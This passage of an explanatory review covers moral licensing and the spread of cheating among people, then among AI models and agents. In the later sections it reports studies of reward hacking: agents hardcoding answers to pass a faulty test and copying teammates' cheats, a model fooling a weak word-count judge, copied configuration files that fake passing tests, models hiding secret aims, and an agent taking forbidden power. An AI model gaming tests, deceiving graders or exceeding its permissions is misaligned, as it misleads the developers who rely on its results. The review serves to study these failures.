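The evidence about a second bad act is thin, though. It comes from only 18 effects, and the interval around their average runs from −0.28 to 0.24. These data therefore can't rule out a tendency to behave badly again that is about as large as the uncorrected estimate for licensing. Some individual studies did find such a tendency. Cornelissen and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who recalled something unethical they had done cheated more if they thought about it in terms of abstract values, and less if they thought about its immediate consequences.

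The review also provides little evidence on escalation within one repeated task. Ferguson and colleagues excluded studies that track behaviour over time, because other events could affect how people see themselves between the first act and the last. The studies they included typically measured a single act that followed an earlier one, often of a different kind.

Someone who has lied about thirty jars of pennies has learned something about whether lying in that task is safe, but someone who recalls an old betrayal before a matrix test has learned nothing about whether cheating on the test is safe. Lies could therefore grow over a session even if wrongdoing has no effect on people's general character.

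### Whether training can keep a moral account

To behave as the credits account describes, a model would need a stored record of its good conduct that lets it cheat later. Ordinary training on honest answers creates no such record. It makes honest answers more probable, and the next update starts from the new weights. If the change spreads to other tasks, it should make the model more honest on those tasks too. The two-character calculation gives the same prediction, because each honest act is evidence for the honest character.

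A limit on the average rate of violations is different. Suppose a developer wants a model to earn as much reward as possible while breaking a rule in at most 5% of its answers. A common way to enforce this is to deduct a penalty for each violation and adjust its size after every round of training:

new penalty = old penalty + step × (violation rate − limit)

The penalty rises when the model breaks the rule more often than the limit allows and falls when violations drop below the limit, but it can't fall below zero. For example, the limit might be 5%, the step 5, and the gain from a cheat 1 point before the penalty.

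| Round | Violation rate | Penalty during the round | Net gain from a cheat | Next penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1.1 |

The violation rates are invented, but the penalties are calculated from the formula. After two rounds of good behaviour, the penalty has fallen so far that training starts to reward cheating. The cheating rate then exceeds the limit until the penalty rises above 1 again.

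As long as the penalty has not hit zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum over all rounds of the violation rate minus the limit. Each round below the limit therefore lowers the penalty, like a deposit in a bank account, and each round above it raises the penalty, like a withdrawal. A positive penalty stays constant only when the violation rate is exactly 5%, so if cheating is advantageous, the limit works more like a target.

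The average also doesn't show which prompts the model cheats on. If only a tenth of the prompts offer a chance to cheat, a model can cheat on half of those and still meet the 5% limit. Adding easy prompts that the model always answers honestly would lower the average, and with it the penalty for cheating on the hard ones. A developer can avoid this by keeping the penalty fixed, setting a separate limit for each kind of task, or never letting the penalty fall.

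Real methods use adjustable penalties of this kind. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023 for training chatbots, limits the average harmfulness of a model's answers and changes the weight on harm as training proceeds. It limits harm in general, not dishonesty specifically. The comparison with moral credits is also imperfect, because the training program, not the model, keeps track of past harm. The model can't use that record to decide whether to lie, and the tracking stops when training ends.

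An effect closer to credentials could arise if a grader reads the whole conversation. Suppose a cheat earns 1 point and the grader deducts 2 if it catches the cheat. If the grader catches 60% of ambiguous cheats, a cheat loses 0.2 points on average. If earlier good behaviour makes the grader more trusting, so that it catches only 20%, a cheat gains 0.6 on average. Reinforcement learning would then favour behaving well first and cheating afterwards. This is a prediction from the reward rule, not an experimental result, though it would fit the evidence that people's licensing depends on an audience.

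### Models with a record of good deeds

Models might also learn licensing from human writing, in which many people excuse themselves this way. The one direct test that appears to exist found the opposite. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked eight small open models to play a named character facing a moral choice. In one example, Alex receives €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first described something good, neutral or bad that the character had done in an unrelated situation.

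The models tended to make the moral choice more often after a good history than after a bad one. The difference ranged from 0.1 percentage points in the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, to 15.4 points in Gemma 2 9B, and was statistically significant in five of the eight models. Most of the effect came from the good histories. Two or three good deeds generally made the moral choice even more likely, whereas under the credits account more good deeds should have allowed worse behaviour. One model, Ministral 8B, showed signs of compensation, making the moral choice more often after a bad history than after a neutral one.

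However, the histories described the actions of a fictional character, not the models' own. When the researchers attributed the history to somebody else, its effect shrank in four models, but the history still changed the choices of three. Some of the effect may therefore come from the general moral tone of the prompt.

An experiment on censorship comes closer to giving a model a record of its own good conduct. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, even though they sometimes answer the same questions correctly. In one method, they put 16 truthful answers that the model had written to unrelated questions into the context before asking about a censored subject. This was one of the most reliable ways to make the model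 more truthful, although more examples did not always help.

That looks like positive consistency, but a model that continues patterns in text would behave the same way without any view of its own character. The models also gained nothing by lying in this experiment. Moral licensing is supposed to help people give in to temptation, so a full test would need to reward the later lie.

Models can weigh good deeds against bad ones when they judge other people. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) describes 29,134 choices in which ten leading models compared people who had each done several things. The models mostly added up the acts, but they favored a person with one outstanding good deed and a minor wrong over a person with two minor good deeds, even when the totals were nearly equal. These judgments of other people do not show whether a model would weigh its own conduct the same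 way.

In one simulation, agents planned to make up for a wrong before committing it. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) quotes an agent based on Qwen 2.5 72B that decided to take power from a forbidden grid. The agent expected to feel guilty and planned to use the power to help others later. A person might similarly justify a theft by promising to give some of the money away. But we can't tell from a few quoted passages how often agents reasoned like this, or whether they would have left the grid alone without a plan to make amends.

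### Whether training in honesty carries over

Most experiments so far have found that training a model to be honest about one thing either makes it more honest about others or leaves its other behaviour unchanged. If honesty training licensed dishonesty, the model should instead lie more about other things.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gave a wrong answer in half of them, but in all of them it answered truthfully when asked whether it had been correct. The researchers then gave the model quite different tasks with a secret aim. For example, they instructed it to arrange a group's travel using only American Airlines flights, even when they cost far more, and to keep this aim confidential.

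When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret aim. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted having one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. On a standard score that combines missed and false confessions, where 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and the original scored 0. In a longer interrogation, the fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

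Fine-tuning the model to admit mistakes made it more honest about its conduct, but it still pursued its secret aims as successfully as before, and a monitoring model found them no easier to detect. It also followed developers' instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's, 61% of the time instead of 72%. The instructions to keep its aims secret were of this kind, so some of its confessions may reflect disobedience more than honesty.

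Honesty spread much more widely when the model admitted mistakes it had learned to make itself. In a variation, the text still contained the wrong answers, but the model trained only on the admissions, so it never learned to make the mistakes. The wider honesty then largely disappeared.

The 1 − p factor in supervised fine-tuning helps to explain this, because it weakens the push towards answers that a model already favours. Before any training, GPT-4.1 assessed its earlier answers correctly 99% of the time, so it had almost nothing to learn from the admissions. Training it only to give wrong answers cut that accuracy to 72%. If we treat these accuracies as rough probabilities, the push towards an honest admission rises from 0.01 to 0.28. Honesty training may therefore do little unless it covers situations in which the model would otherwise be dishonest.

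Li and colleagues also ran an experiment using questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training the model to label its answers according to the facts mostly failed to make it more honest elsewhere, but training it to label them according to its apparent beliefs worked much better, even though those labels were false. The model seems to have learned a general habit of reporting its beliefs. A follow-up, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, changed the training data to remove an unwanted side effect of the method, but this also made the method less effective.

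Those models had been told to lie. The censored models studied by Casademunt and colleagues are a more realistic test because they learned their false answers during their developers' ordinary training. Fine-tuning them on general examples of honesty, none about the censored subjects, was among the most reliable ways to make them more truthful. None of the methods removed all of the false answers.

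OpenAI has tried to keep a model's honesty separate from the rest of its behaviour. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model answers a request, then writes a confession listing what the answer should have done and whether it did. The confession earns a reward only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the answer.

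In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and a weak judge that counted badly graded both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures, but the model came to report them in its confessions almost every time.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, cheating is more likely to earn the first reward. But once the model has cheated, it can point to evidence of the cheating, and an honest confession is more likely to be rewarded than a false one if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

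Some of the gains from confession training may come from the model being more thorough rather than more honest. In a separate set of tests, the trained model was more likely to say that its misbehaviour had broken a specific requirement, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure. But OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's confessions either. On a test of deliberately poor performance, confessions appeared to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

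Confession training could also cause licensing, since a model that can confess and keep its reward might have less reason to avoid cheating. The reward rule doesn't support this idea, because the answer earns the same reward whether or not a confession follows. The word-count experiment can't settle the question, because OpenAI did not train a second model on the same task without confessions and compare how often the two cheated.

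*Split Personality Training* (2026) confines the honest character to an adapter that stays switched off while the main model works, so training the adapter can't affect the model's ordinary answers. The training therefore can't make the main model cheat more or make it more honest.

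## How cheating spreads among people

Escalation and moral licensing are effects of a person's own past acts, but other people's acts may matter too. Someone who sees a colleague pad an expense claim may start doing the same for at least four reasons. If the colleague gets away with it, padding looks less risky. It may also look normal (psychologists call a belief about what most people do a descriptive norm). The person may learn from the colleague how to do it, for example by finding out that the accounts department never asks for taxi receipts. And if the two share a bonus that depends on both their claims, each loses money when the other claims honestly.

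| Route | What changes for the observer | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating goes unpunished | The apparent risk | Knowing from the start that nobody can detect cheating |
| Descriptive norm | The belief about what people do | Learning that most people are honest |
| Method | Knowledge of how to cheat | Everyone already knowing how |
| Shared interest | Who gains from a lie | Paying each person separately |

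We can learn little from matrix and dice tasks about how cheating methods spread, because every participant already knows the method, which is just to write down a higher number.

### A cheater in the room

Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) ran the best-known experiment on contagion, reported in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*. They gave 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University five minutes to solve 20 matrices and offered 50 cents for each one solved. In some sessions the experimenter checked the answers, while in others the students shredded their worksheets and paid themselves from an envelope of cash.

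In two further versions of the shredding sessions, an actor stood up after about a minute, said he had solved everything and left with the full $10, although nobody could have finished that quickly. He wore a plain T-shirt in one version and, in the other, a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt that marked him as an outsider.

Students who shredded their worksheets claimed to have solved over 50% more matrices than students whose answers the experimenter checked. They claimed still more after seeing an actor in a plain shirt cheat, and less after seeing an actor who seemed to be an outsider cheat. Nine of the 37 students who saw the actor in the plain shirt (24.3%) claimed to have solved all 20 matrices, compared with one of the 28 who saw the apparent outsider (3.6%).

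Both versions of the actor showed equally well that cheating went unpunished, so a change in the apparent risk can't easily explain the difference. Gino and colleagues concluded that people follow the norms of their own group and distance themselves from outsiders who misbehave. However, they assigned whole sessions to the four conditions and ran only 12 sessions. Students in the same room could also have influenced one another.

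More seriously, nobody can check the data. Gino's co-authors report what they know about the paper on Many Co-Authors' page *Paper #135*. Ayal states there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, and Ariely states that he does not know. Both say they never had the raw data, and none are available. No journal appears to have retracted the paper or attached a warning to it, but its numbers are weak evidence given the other cases involving Gino and Ariely.

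Ayal lists three studies by other teams as conceptual replications. In one, from 1990, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that seeing someone drop litter made people litter less in a clean place and more in a dirty one. (The 2009 paper reverses this result.) This suggests that surroundings affect how people respond to a violation, but the experiment did not compare insiders with outsiders. In another, Aksoy and Palma found that people cheated more when members of their own group could see them than when outsiders could, which is an effect of being watched rather than of seeing someone else cheat.

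The third, by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall, comes closest. People behaved worse after seeing a member of their own group behave immorally, and better after seeing an outsider do so. But the in-group effect appeared only if the behaviour was not too extreme, whereas Gino's actor cheated as much as the task allowed.

### Learning what other people claimed

*Conforming with peers in honesty and cooperation* (Isler and Gächter, 2022) provides cleaner evidence from an online experiment with 815 people. In each round, participants thought of a digit from 0 to 9, saw a randomly drawn digit, and could claim 50 cents by reporting that the two matched. An honest person would claim about two matches in 20 rounds, but participants claimed more than five on average.

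After 20 rounds, 329 of the participants guessed how many matches a randomly chosen peer had claimed, then learned the number the peer had actually claimed. The others received no information about a peer. Everyone then played another 20 rounds. Nobody's pay depended on anyone else's honesty, no experimenter could see what people had thought of, and everyone already knew how to cheat, so any influence most likely came through the descriptive norm.

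Participants whose peer had claimed more than average increased their own claims by 0.66 matches, and those whose peer had claimed less than average reduced theirs by 0.28. People who saw no peer's claim increased theirs by 0.13. Each extra match a peer claimed raised a participant's own claims by about 0.10, so someone whose peer claimed 12 matches instead of 2 would claim about one more.

An effect of this size fades quickly as it passes from person to person. Suppose one person makes ten extra false claims and each later person sees only the claims of the person before. The second person makes one extra false claim, the third makes 0.1, and everyone after the first person makes about 1.1 in total. A cheater with a large audience can do more damage. If 50 people watched the same cheater and each responded as strongly as the second person, they would make about 50 extra false claims in total.

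Learning what other people claimed can also make someone more honest. In this experiment, 58.1% of those who received information had overestimated their peer's claims, and 32.8% had underestimated them. Those who had overestimated then claimed less than people who saw nothing, and those who had underestimated claimed more. Reporting only the average change could miss both effects.

Heiko Rauhut found a similar pattern in 2013 with repeated die rolls. Information about the group had no clear effect overall, but people who had underestimated its dishonesty became less honest and those who had overestimated it became more honest. Everyone received the same information, so this result compares people with different expectations, who may also differ in other ways. Isler and Gächter avoided this problem in their main comparison by choosing each person's peer at random.

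Other studies have found less peer influence. *Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut) tested whether knowledge of other people's violations spreads cheating by itself, using a die-rolling experiment with 466 people and no threat of punishment. *Homophily, Peer Effects, and Dishonesty* (Charroin, Fortin and Villeval, 2021) lists it among the studies that found no peer effects. In two experiments reported in *Peer Effects in Unethical Behavior* (Pascual-Ezama, Dunfield and colleagues, 2015), people cheated less when working alongside peers, and merely suspecting a peer of dishonesty did not affect cheating. Peers can observe cheating as well as set an example, so their presence may reduce or increase it.

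### Pairs who lie together

People's influence on each other is easier to see when they profit from the same lie. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), one player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each of the 20 pairs played 20 rounds.

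Honest pairs would match in one round out of six (16.7%) and earn about €0.58 each per round. The actual pairs reported a match in 81.5% of rounds and earned €4.28 each. When 36 other people played both roles alone, they reported matches in 55% of rounds. Working with a partner therefore increased lying, although people also lied a great deal alone.

Some people will evidently lie as a favour to a partner, even when they gain nothing themselves. In another version, the second player received €1 whatever happened, and only the first player profited from a match. Second players still reported matches in about 41% of rounds, more than twice the rate expected from honest reports.

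Weisel and Shalvi also looked for brazen liars, meaning first players who reported a six every time and second players who reported a match every time. All five second players with a brazen partner were brazen themselves, compared with five of the other 15. In later sessions in Britain, the figures were five of seven and seven of 33. The experimenters formed the pairs, so dishonest people had not sought each other out, and these results are evidence of influence. But a first player who always reports a six also raises the reward for a false match, from an average of €3.50 to €6, so we can't tell how much of the influence came from the example and how much from the money.

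Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined 123 experimental conditions in which 10,923 people could lie together for profit. Their analysis of mutual influence used 32 versions of Weisel and Shalvi's game in which both players had the same incentives, with 2,716 participants. Among second players, 67.7% of those with a brazen partner were brazen too, compared with 25.5% of those without one.

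Pooling experiments in this way can exaggerate how much players influence each other, because a version of the game that tempts everyone to lie will have many brazen liars in both roles. Leib and colleagues accounted for differences between versions in their statistical model and still found an association, but they caution that their results do not establish causation.

Leib and colleagues also found that pairs whose first player began by reporting a six went on to earn 51.8% of the maximum possible gain over honest earnings, compared with 20.2% for other pairs. They suggest that organisations should therefore act on early signs of wrongdoing. But dishonest people are more likely to open with a six, so here too the opening report may only identify pairs that would have lied anyway.

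Lying also increased slightly as the game went on. First players' average report rose by 0.009 per round, or less than 0.2 over 20 rounds. This is some evidence for escalation, but partners saw each other's reports after every round, so the increase could have come from mutual influence or growing confidence that nobody would object.

Across the tasks that Leib and colleagues compared, groups lied less when their gains came at the expense of other participants or a charity instead of the experimenters. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes a preregistered study in which a benefit to charity, apparently serving as an excuse, increased cheating more than a partner's dishonesty did.

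### When cheaters choose one another

Outside the laboratory, friends or colleagues may cheat at similar rates because they influence each other, because they face the same temptations, or because similar people chose each other's company. A correlation in cheating within groups does not separate these causes.

In a hypothetical office, 200 people work in pairs. Half of them pad 50% of their expense claims, the other half pad 10%, and colleagues never influence each other's behaviour. If a manager forms the pairs at random, knowing how much one partner cheats doesn't help predict how much the other does. In a second version of the office, people choose their partners, and 80% of each group end up with someone from the same group.

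| How the pairs form | Average padding by people whose partner pads 50% | Average padding by people whose partner pads 10% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| By choice | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% | 24 points |

People with a dishonest partner now cheat more than twice as much as people with a fairly honest one, although neither partner has influenced the other. The two groups' cheating rates differ by 24 points and their partners' rates by 40, so a researcher who mistook the gap for contagion would estimate that each extra point of cheating by a partner adds 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6 points to one's own. That is six times the effect that Isler and Gächter found with random peers.

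The mistake becomes clear if the manager moves someone who pads 10% of claims next to someone who pads 50%. If influence were 0.6, the newcomer's rate would rise by 24 points, to 34%. In this office it stays at 10%. With influence as weak as in Isler and Gächter's experiment, it would rise to 14%.

A shared environment can have the same effect even when people don't choose their peers. If one branch of a firm checks receipts and another does not, employees in the second branch may all pad their expense claims more, even if they never meet.

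Experimenters can create such sorting deliberately. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, Gross and De Dreu (2021) classified people as rule followers or rule violators, then paired followers with followers and violators with violators for the matching-dice game. According to Leib and colleagues, pairs of violators gained 40.7% of the maximum possible amount above honest earnings, and pairs of followers gained 15.7%. The partners may also have influenced each other, but the two kinds of pair differed in rule following before the game began.

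Some people also choose dishonest partners when they can. In a 2018 study described by Charroin and colleagues, Jörg Gross and other researchers let players in a similar game change partners. Dishonest players switched to look for another dishonest player. Some honest players stayed with a partner who lied, and so profited from the lies without lying themselves.

Charroin's team measured selection and influence in the same experiment. Participants counted the zeros in grids of digits for pay, and chose whether to report their own scores or have the computer calculate them. They first worked alone, then with the average results of two earlier participants in view. In one condition, the experimenters assigned these peers at random. In another, participants chose between peers who had reported their own scores and peers whose scores the computer had calculated.

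In one experiment, people who had cheated when alone told larger lies when their peers had higher scores, but only if the peers had also reported those scores themselves. People who had been honest when alone did not lie more.

Given a choice, participants who cheated also tended to pick peers who had self-reported their scores, while honest participants had no clear preference. The published version, *Peer effects, self-selection and dishonesty* (Charroin, Fortin and Villeval, 2022), attributes this to a wish for self-serving information rather than a liking for similar people. If so, dishonest people may seek out bad examples to excuse their own behavior.

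Chosen peers influenced participants about as much as assigned ones did, so selection did not bias the estimate of influence in this case. But the researchers knew how everyone had behaved alone, which is rarely possible in a real workplace.

Ben-Achour (2018), in *How one shady employee can poison the workplace*, interviewed Will Gerken about a study he did with Stephen Dimmock and Nathaniel Graham on how misconduct spreads among financial advisers. They studied mergers between firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they had not chosen. An adviser was 37% more likely to commit misconduct after encountering a new colleague with a record of it. The team compared branches of the same merging firm, so a change in company-wide policy is an unlikely explanation. This is among the best evidence that serious misconduct can spread between colleagues, though it does not show whether the newcomers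 taught a method, changed the norm or made misconduct look safer.

### Disorder, countries and banks

People may also learn about dishonesty from their surroundings without seeing anyone cheat. In 2008, Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox in the Dutch city of Groningen, with a €5 note visible inside. When the mailbox and the ground around it were clean, 13% of passers-by stole the envelope. When the mailbox had graffiti on it, 27% did, and when there was litter around it, 25% did.

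The researchers created the disorder themselves, so the difference is unlikely to come from dishonest people preferring untidy streets. The result suggests that traces of one kind of rule-breaking can cause strangers to break other rules. The reason is unclear, because people may take graffiti as a sign either that others there ignore rules or that nobody is watching.

Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring tested the idea again in three field experiments published in 2015. They also found that disorder led to further violations, but only when the stakes were low. In *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (2024), Goerg, Himmler and König likewise treat the spread from one situation to another as conditional, and they studied it in laboratory and field experiments. Visible disorder may encourage petty theft but have little effect on large frauds.

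In a 2016 study, Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz gave 2,568 young people in 23 countries a die-rolling task and ranked the countries on an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. Participants from countries with more rule violations claimed more money on average, but still well below the maximum.

The index used data from 2003, when the participants were too young to have contributed to the corruption or fraud it measured, so their own dishonesty can't have caused their country's score. But Gächter and Schulz could not assign people to countries, which also differ in wealth, schooling and much else. Their results are consistent both with people learning dishonesty by growing up among rule-breakers and with a common environment affecting each person separately, so they don't show that one person's cheating causes another's.

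In a well-known 2014 study of professional culture, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, some answered questions about their jobs and the others about their leisure time.

People who had thought about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, and the others reported winning 51.6%. If no one reported a win as a loss, the first group misreported about 16% of its losing tosses and the second about 3%.

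The bankers were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the difference can't come from dishonest people choosing to work in banking. But nobody in the experiment saw a colleague cheat, so it does not show that cheating spreads from person to person. The questions may have reminded participants of norms they had learned at work, or of the public's low opinion of bankers.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia–Pacific region, and reported in 2019 that thinking about work did not significantly increase dishonesty. The original result may have been due to chance, or to the culture of one bank or region. Selection of banks may also be a problem, because a bank has to agree to take part, and one that expects its staff to cheat has good reason to refuse.

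## How cheating spreads among AI agents and through training data

When two colleagues in an office are both dishonest, it is hard to tell whether one influenced the other or they were alike from the start. Experiments with AI agents largely avoid this problem because a researcher can give copies of one model the same task and change only what each copy sees of the others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments of this kind, with 20,111 agents. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80% ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

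### A faulty test and a shared record

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which had the wrong answer, so a correct program could not pass them all. Suppose the program should add two numbers, but one test lists 5 as the answer to 2 + 2. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could either report the faulty test or submit a correct program and fail.

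Agents in a team could also open a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The check therefore accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

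The gap between 94% and 4% may overstate the influence of teammates. The first cheats in those teams were not planted, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by writing the record in advance. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated when the record contained no cheats, and 96% cheated when it contained one accepted cheat. The same change raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but this effect looks much stronger than the peer influence Isler and Gächter measured in people, who made about one extra false claim for every ten made by a peer.

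### Permission, norm and method

Three of the routes by which cheating may spread among people could also apply here. An agent that sees an accepted cheat could infer that the system permits cheating, learn what its teammates do (a norm) and copy code that works (a method). Vaid tried to separate these routes by changing one feature of the record or instructions at a time. The "acceptance sentence" in the table is a statement to agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

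| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No cheat, only the acceptance sentence | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with neither a label nor the sentence | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" but no sentence | 81% |
| A teammate's cheat with the sentence but no label | 88% |
| A teammate's cheat with both | 96% |
| The same, plus a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

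These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows may mean little. The second row is the clearest evidence that permission leads agents to cheat. Those agents worked alone and saw nobody cheat, yet a single sentence about grading led nearly half of them to break an explicit rule. Permission also explains why 33% of agents cheated in the first round when Vaid first put them in teams, before the record contained anything, because the team instructions included the acceptance sentence and the instructions for lone agents did not.

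Permission can't explain all of the copying, because 64% of agents copied a cheat that nothing marked as acceptable. Agents shown the line about the audit could read that the cheater had been penalised, and 68% of them still cheated.

Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat. But many agents evidently didn't need to be shown, since 44% worked out how to cheat after reading only the acceptance sentence. A teammate's cheat may have more influence as proof that cheating works. A "rejected" label doesn't remove that proof, because agents can run the visible tests themselves. Seeing honest programs fail had a similar but smaller effect. In one experiment, no agent in a team of seven cheated with an empty record, but 14% did after seeing six honest programs that had failed the faulty test, although nothing in those programs showed them how to cheat or gave them permission.

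If the norm mattered greatly, a teammate's cheat should influence agents more than the same code from another source, but the results are mixed. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. But in the first experiment, a working cheat from no named source raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose cheat had been accepted made no further difference. The evidence for permission is therefore stronger than the evidence for a norm. To isolate the norm, an experimenter could tell every agent how to cheat and that the cheat passes, then vary only the number of teammates who had used it.

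Self-perception theory says that people infer their character from their own acts. If models did the same, a cheat that appeared to come from an agent's own earlier attempt should have had more influence than a teammate's cheat, but it had slightly less.

Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", also cheated. It is unclear how much of this cheating resulted from seeing the earlier cheat. In other experiments, between 32% and 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record was empty and they knew how acceptance worked. If the agents in the reviewer experiment also knew this, seeing a rejected cheat may have had little effect.

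### Warnings and networks

An honest agent could reduce the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, such a warning cut cheating from 64% to 21%. In another experiment with one unlabelled cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings.

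Warnings worked much less well when the system had labeled the cheat as accepted. Despite the warning, 82% of agents then cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Where the warning appeared also mattered. A note in the record above an honest agent's code, explaining why that agent had given up, barely reduced the number of agents that copied an accepted cheat (78 of 84, compared with 81 of 84 without the note).

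Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent cheated in each round and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted".

On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

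Vaid assigned the neighbours, and all the agents were copies of the same model, so dishonest agents can't have sought each other out as dishonest people sometimes do. But the gap between 44% and 2% still doesn't come from a randomised comparison, because Vaid controlled only the planted cheater's position. The steady rise after the planted cheat is better evidence of influence than that gap.

### Differences between models

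Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Seeing an accepted cheat made every OpenAI model tested more likely to cheat, as well as two small open models.

An earlier study found a different ordering. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning to produce small open models that cheated on coding problems. They then gave other models three, five or ten of the cheating models' accepted programs for different problems as references. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of references, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%.

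The two studies tested different model versions and different cheats. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass, but it cheated in only 15% to 19% of submissions when the references instead contained a command that ended the tests early. Hu and colleagues point out that the configuration file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, so some models may have copied it without recognising it as a cheat. Vaid's instructions, by contrast, named the forbidden conduct and gave agents an honest alternative.

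GPT-5.5 was also less resistant to contagion than its first attempts suggested. When it could retry after a failed attempt, it cheated in about 15% of cases with three references and 25% with ten. A single ranking of models by their resistance to contagion would therefore be misleading.

Hu and colleagues also calculated when cheating should grow as agents pass work along a chain. Suppose a small share x of the accepted programs in circulation are cheats, and each agent sees k of them. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is about kx. If it then cheats with probability θ, and otherwise solves a share u of problems honestly, the share of cheats among the next agent's accepted programs is about

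new share = (k × θ ÷ u) × x

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, the multiplier is about 0.6 if agents solve 80% of the problems honestly, and cheating dies out. If they solve 25%, the multiplier is 2, so a 1% share of cheats becomes 2%, then 4%, and keeps doubling until it is too large for the approximation to hold. Cheating spreads more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

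The experiments broadly agreed with the formula. Across all problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and in chains of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it grew substantially. The copied programs also gained more comments justifying the cheat, and these became more persuasive. This may have happened simply because agents copied well-justified cheats more readily, although it looks like moral disengagement spreading through a group.

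### What remains after the conversation ends

To test whether cheating persisted, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty.

The context still contained everything from the first problem, including the teammate's cheat and, in most cases, the agent's own. The experiment therefore can't separate contagion from escalation. The teammate's example, the agent's own earlier cheat, or the knowledge that cheating had been accepted could each have made a second cheat more likely.

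The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. Of these new agents, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% cheated if it had not. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

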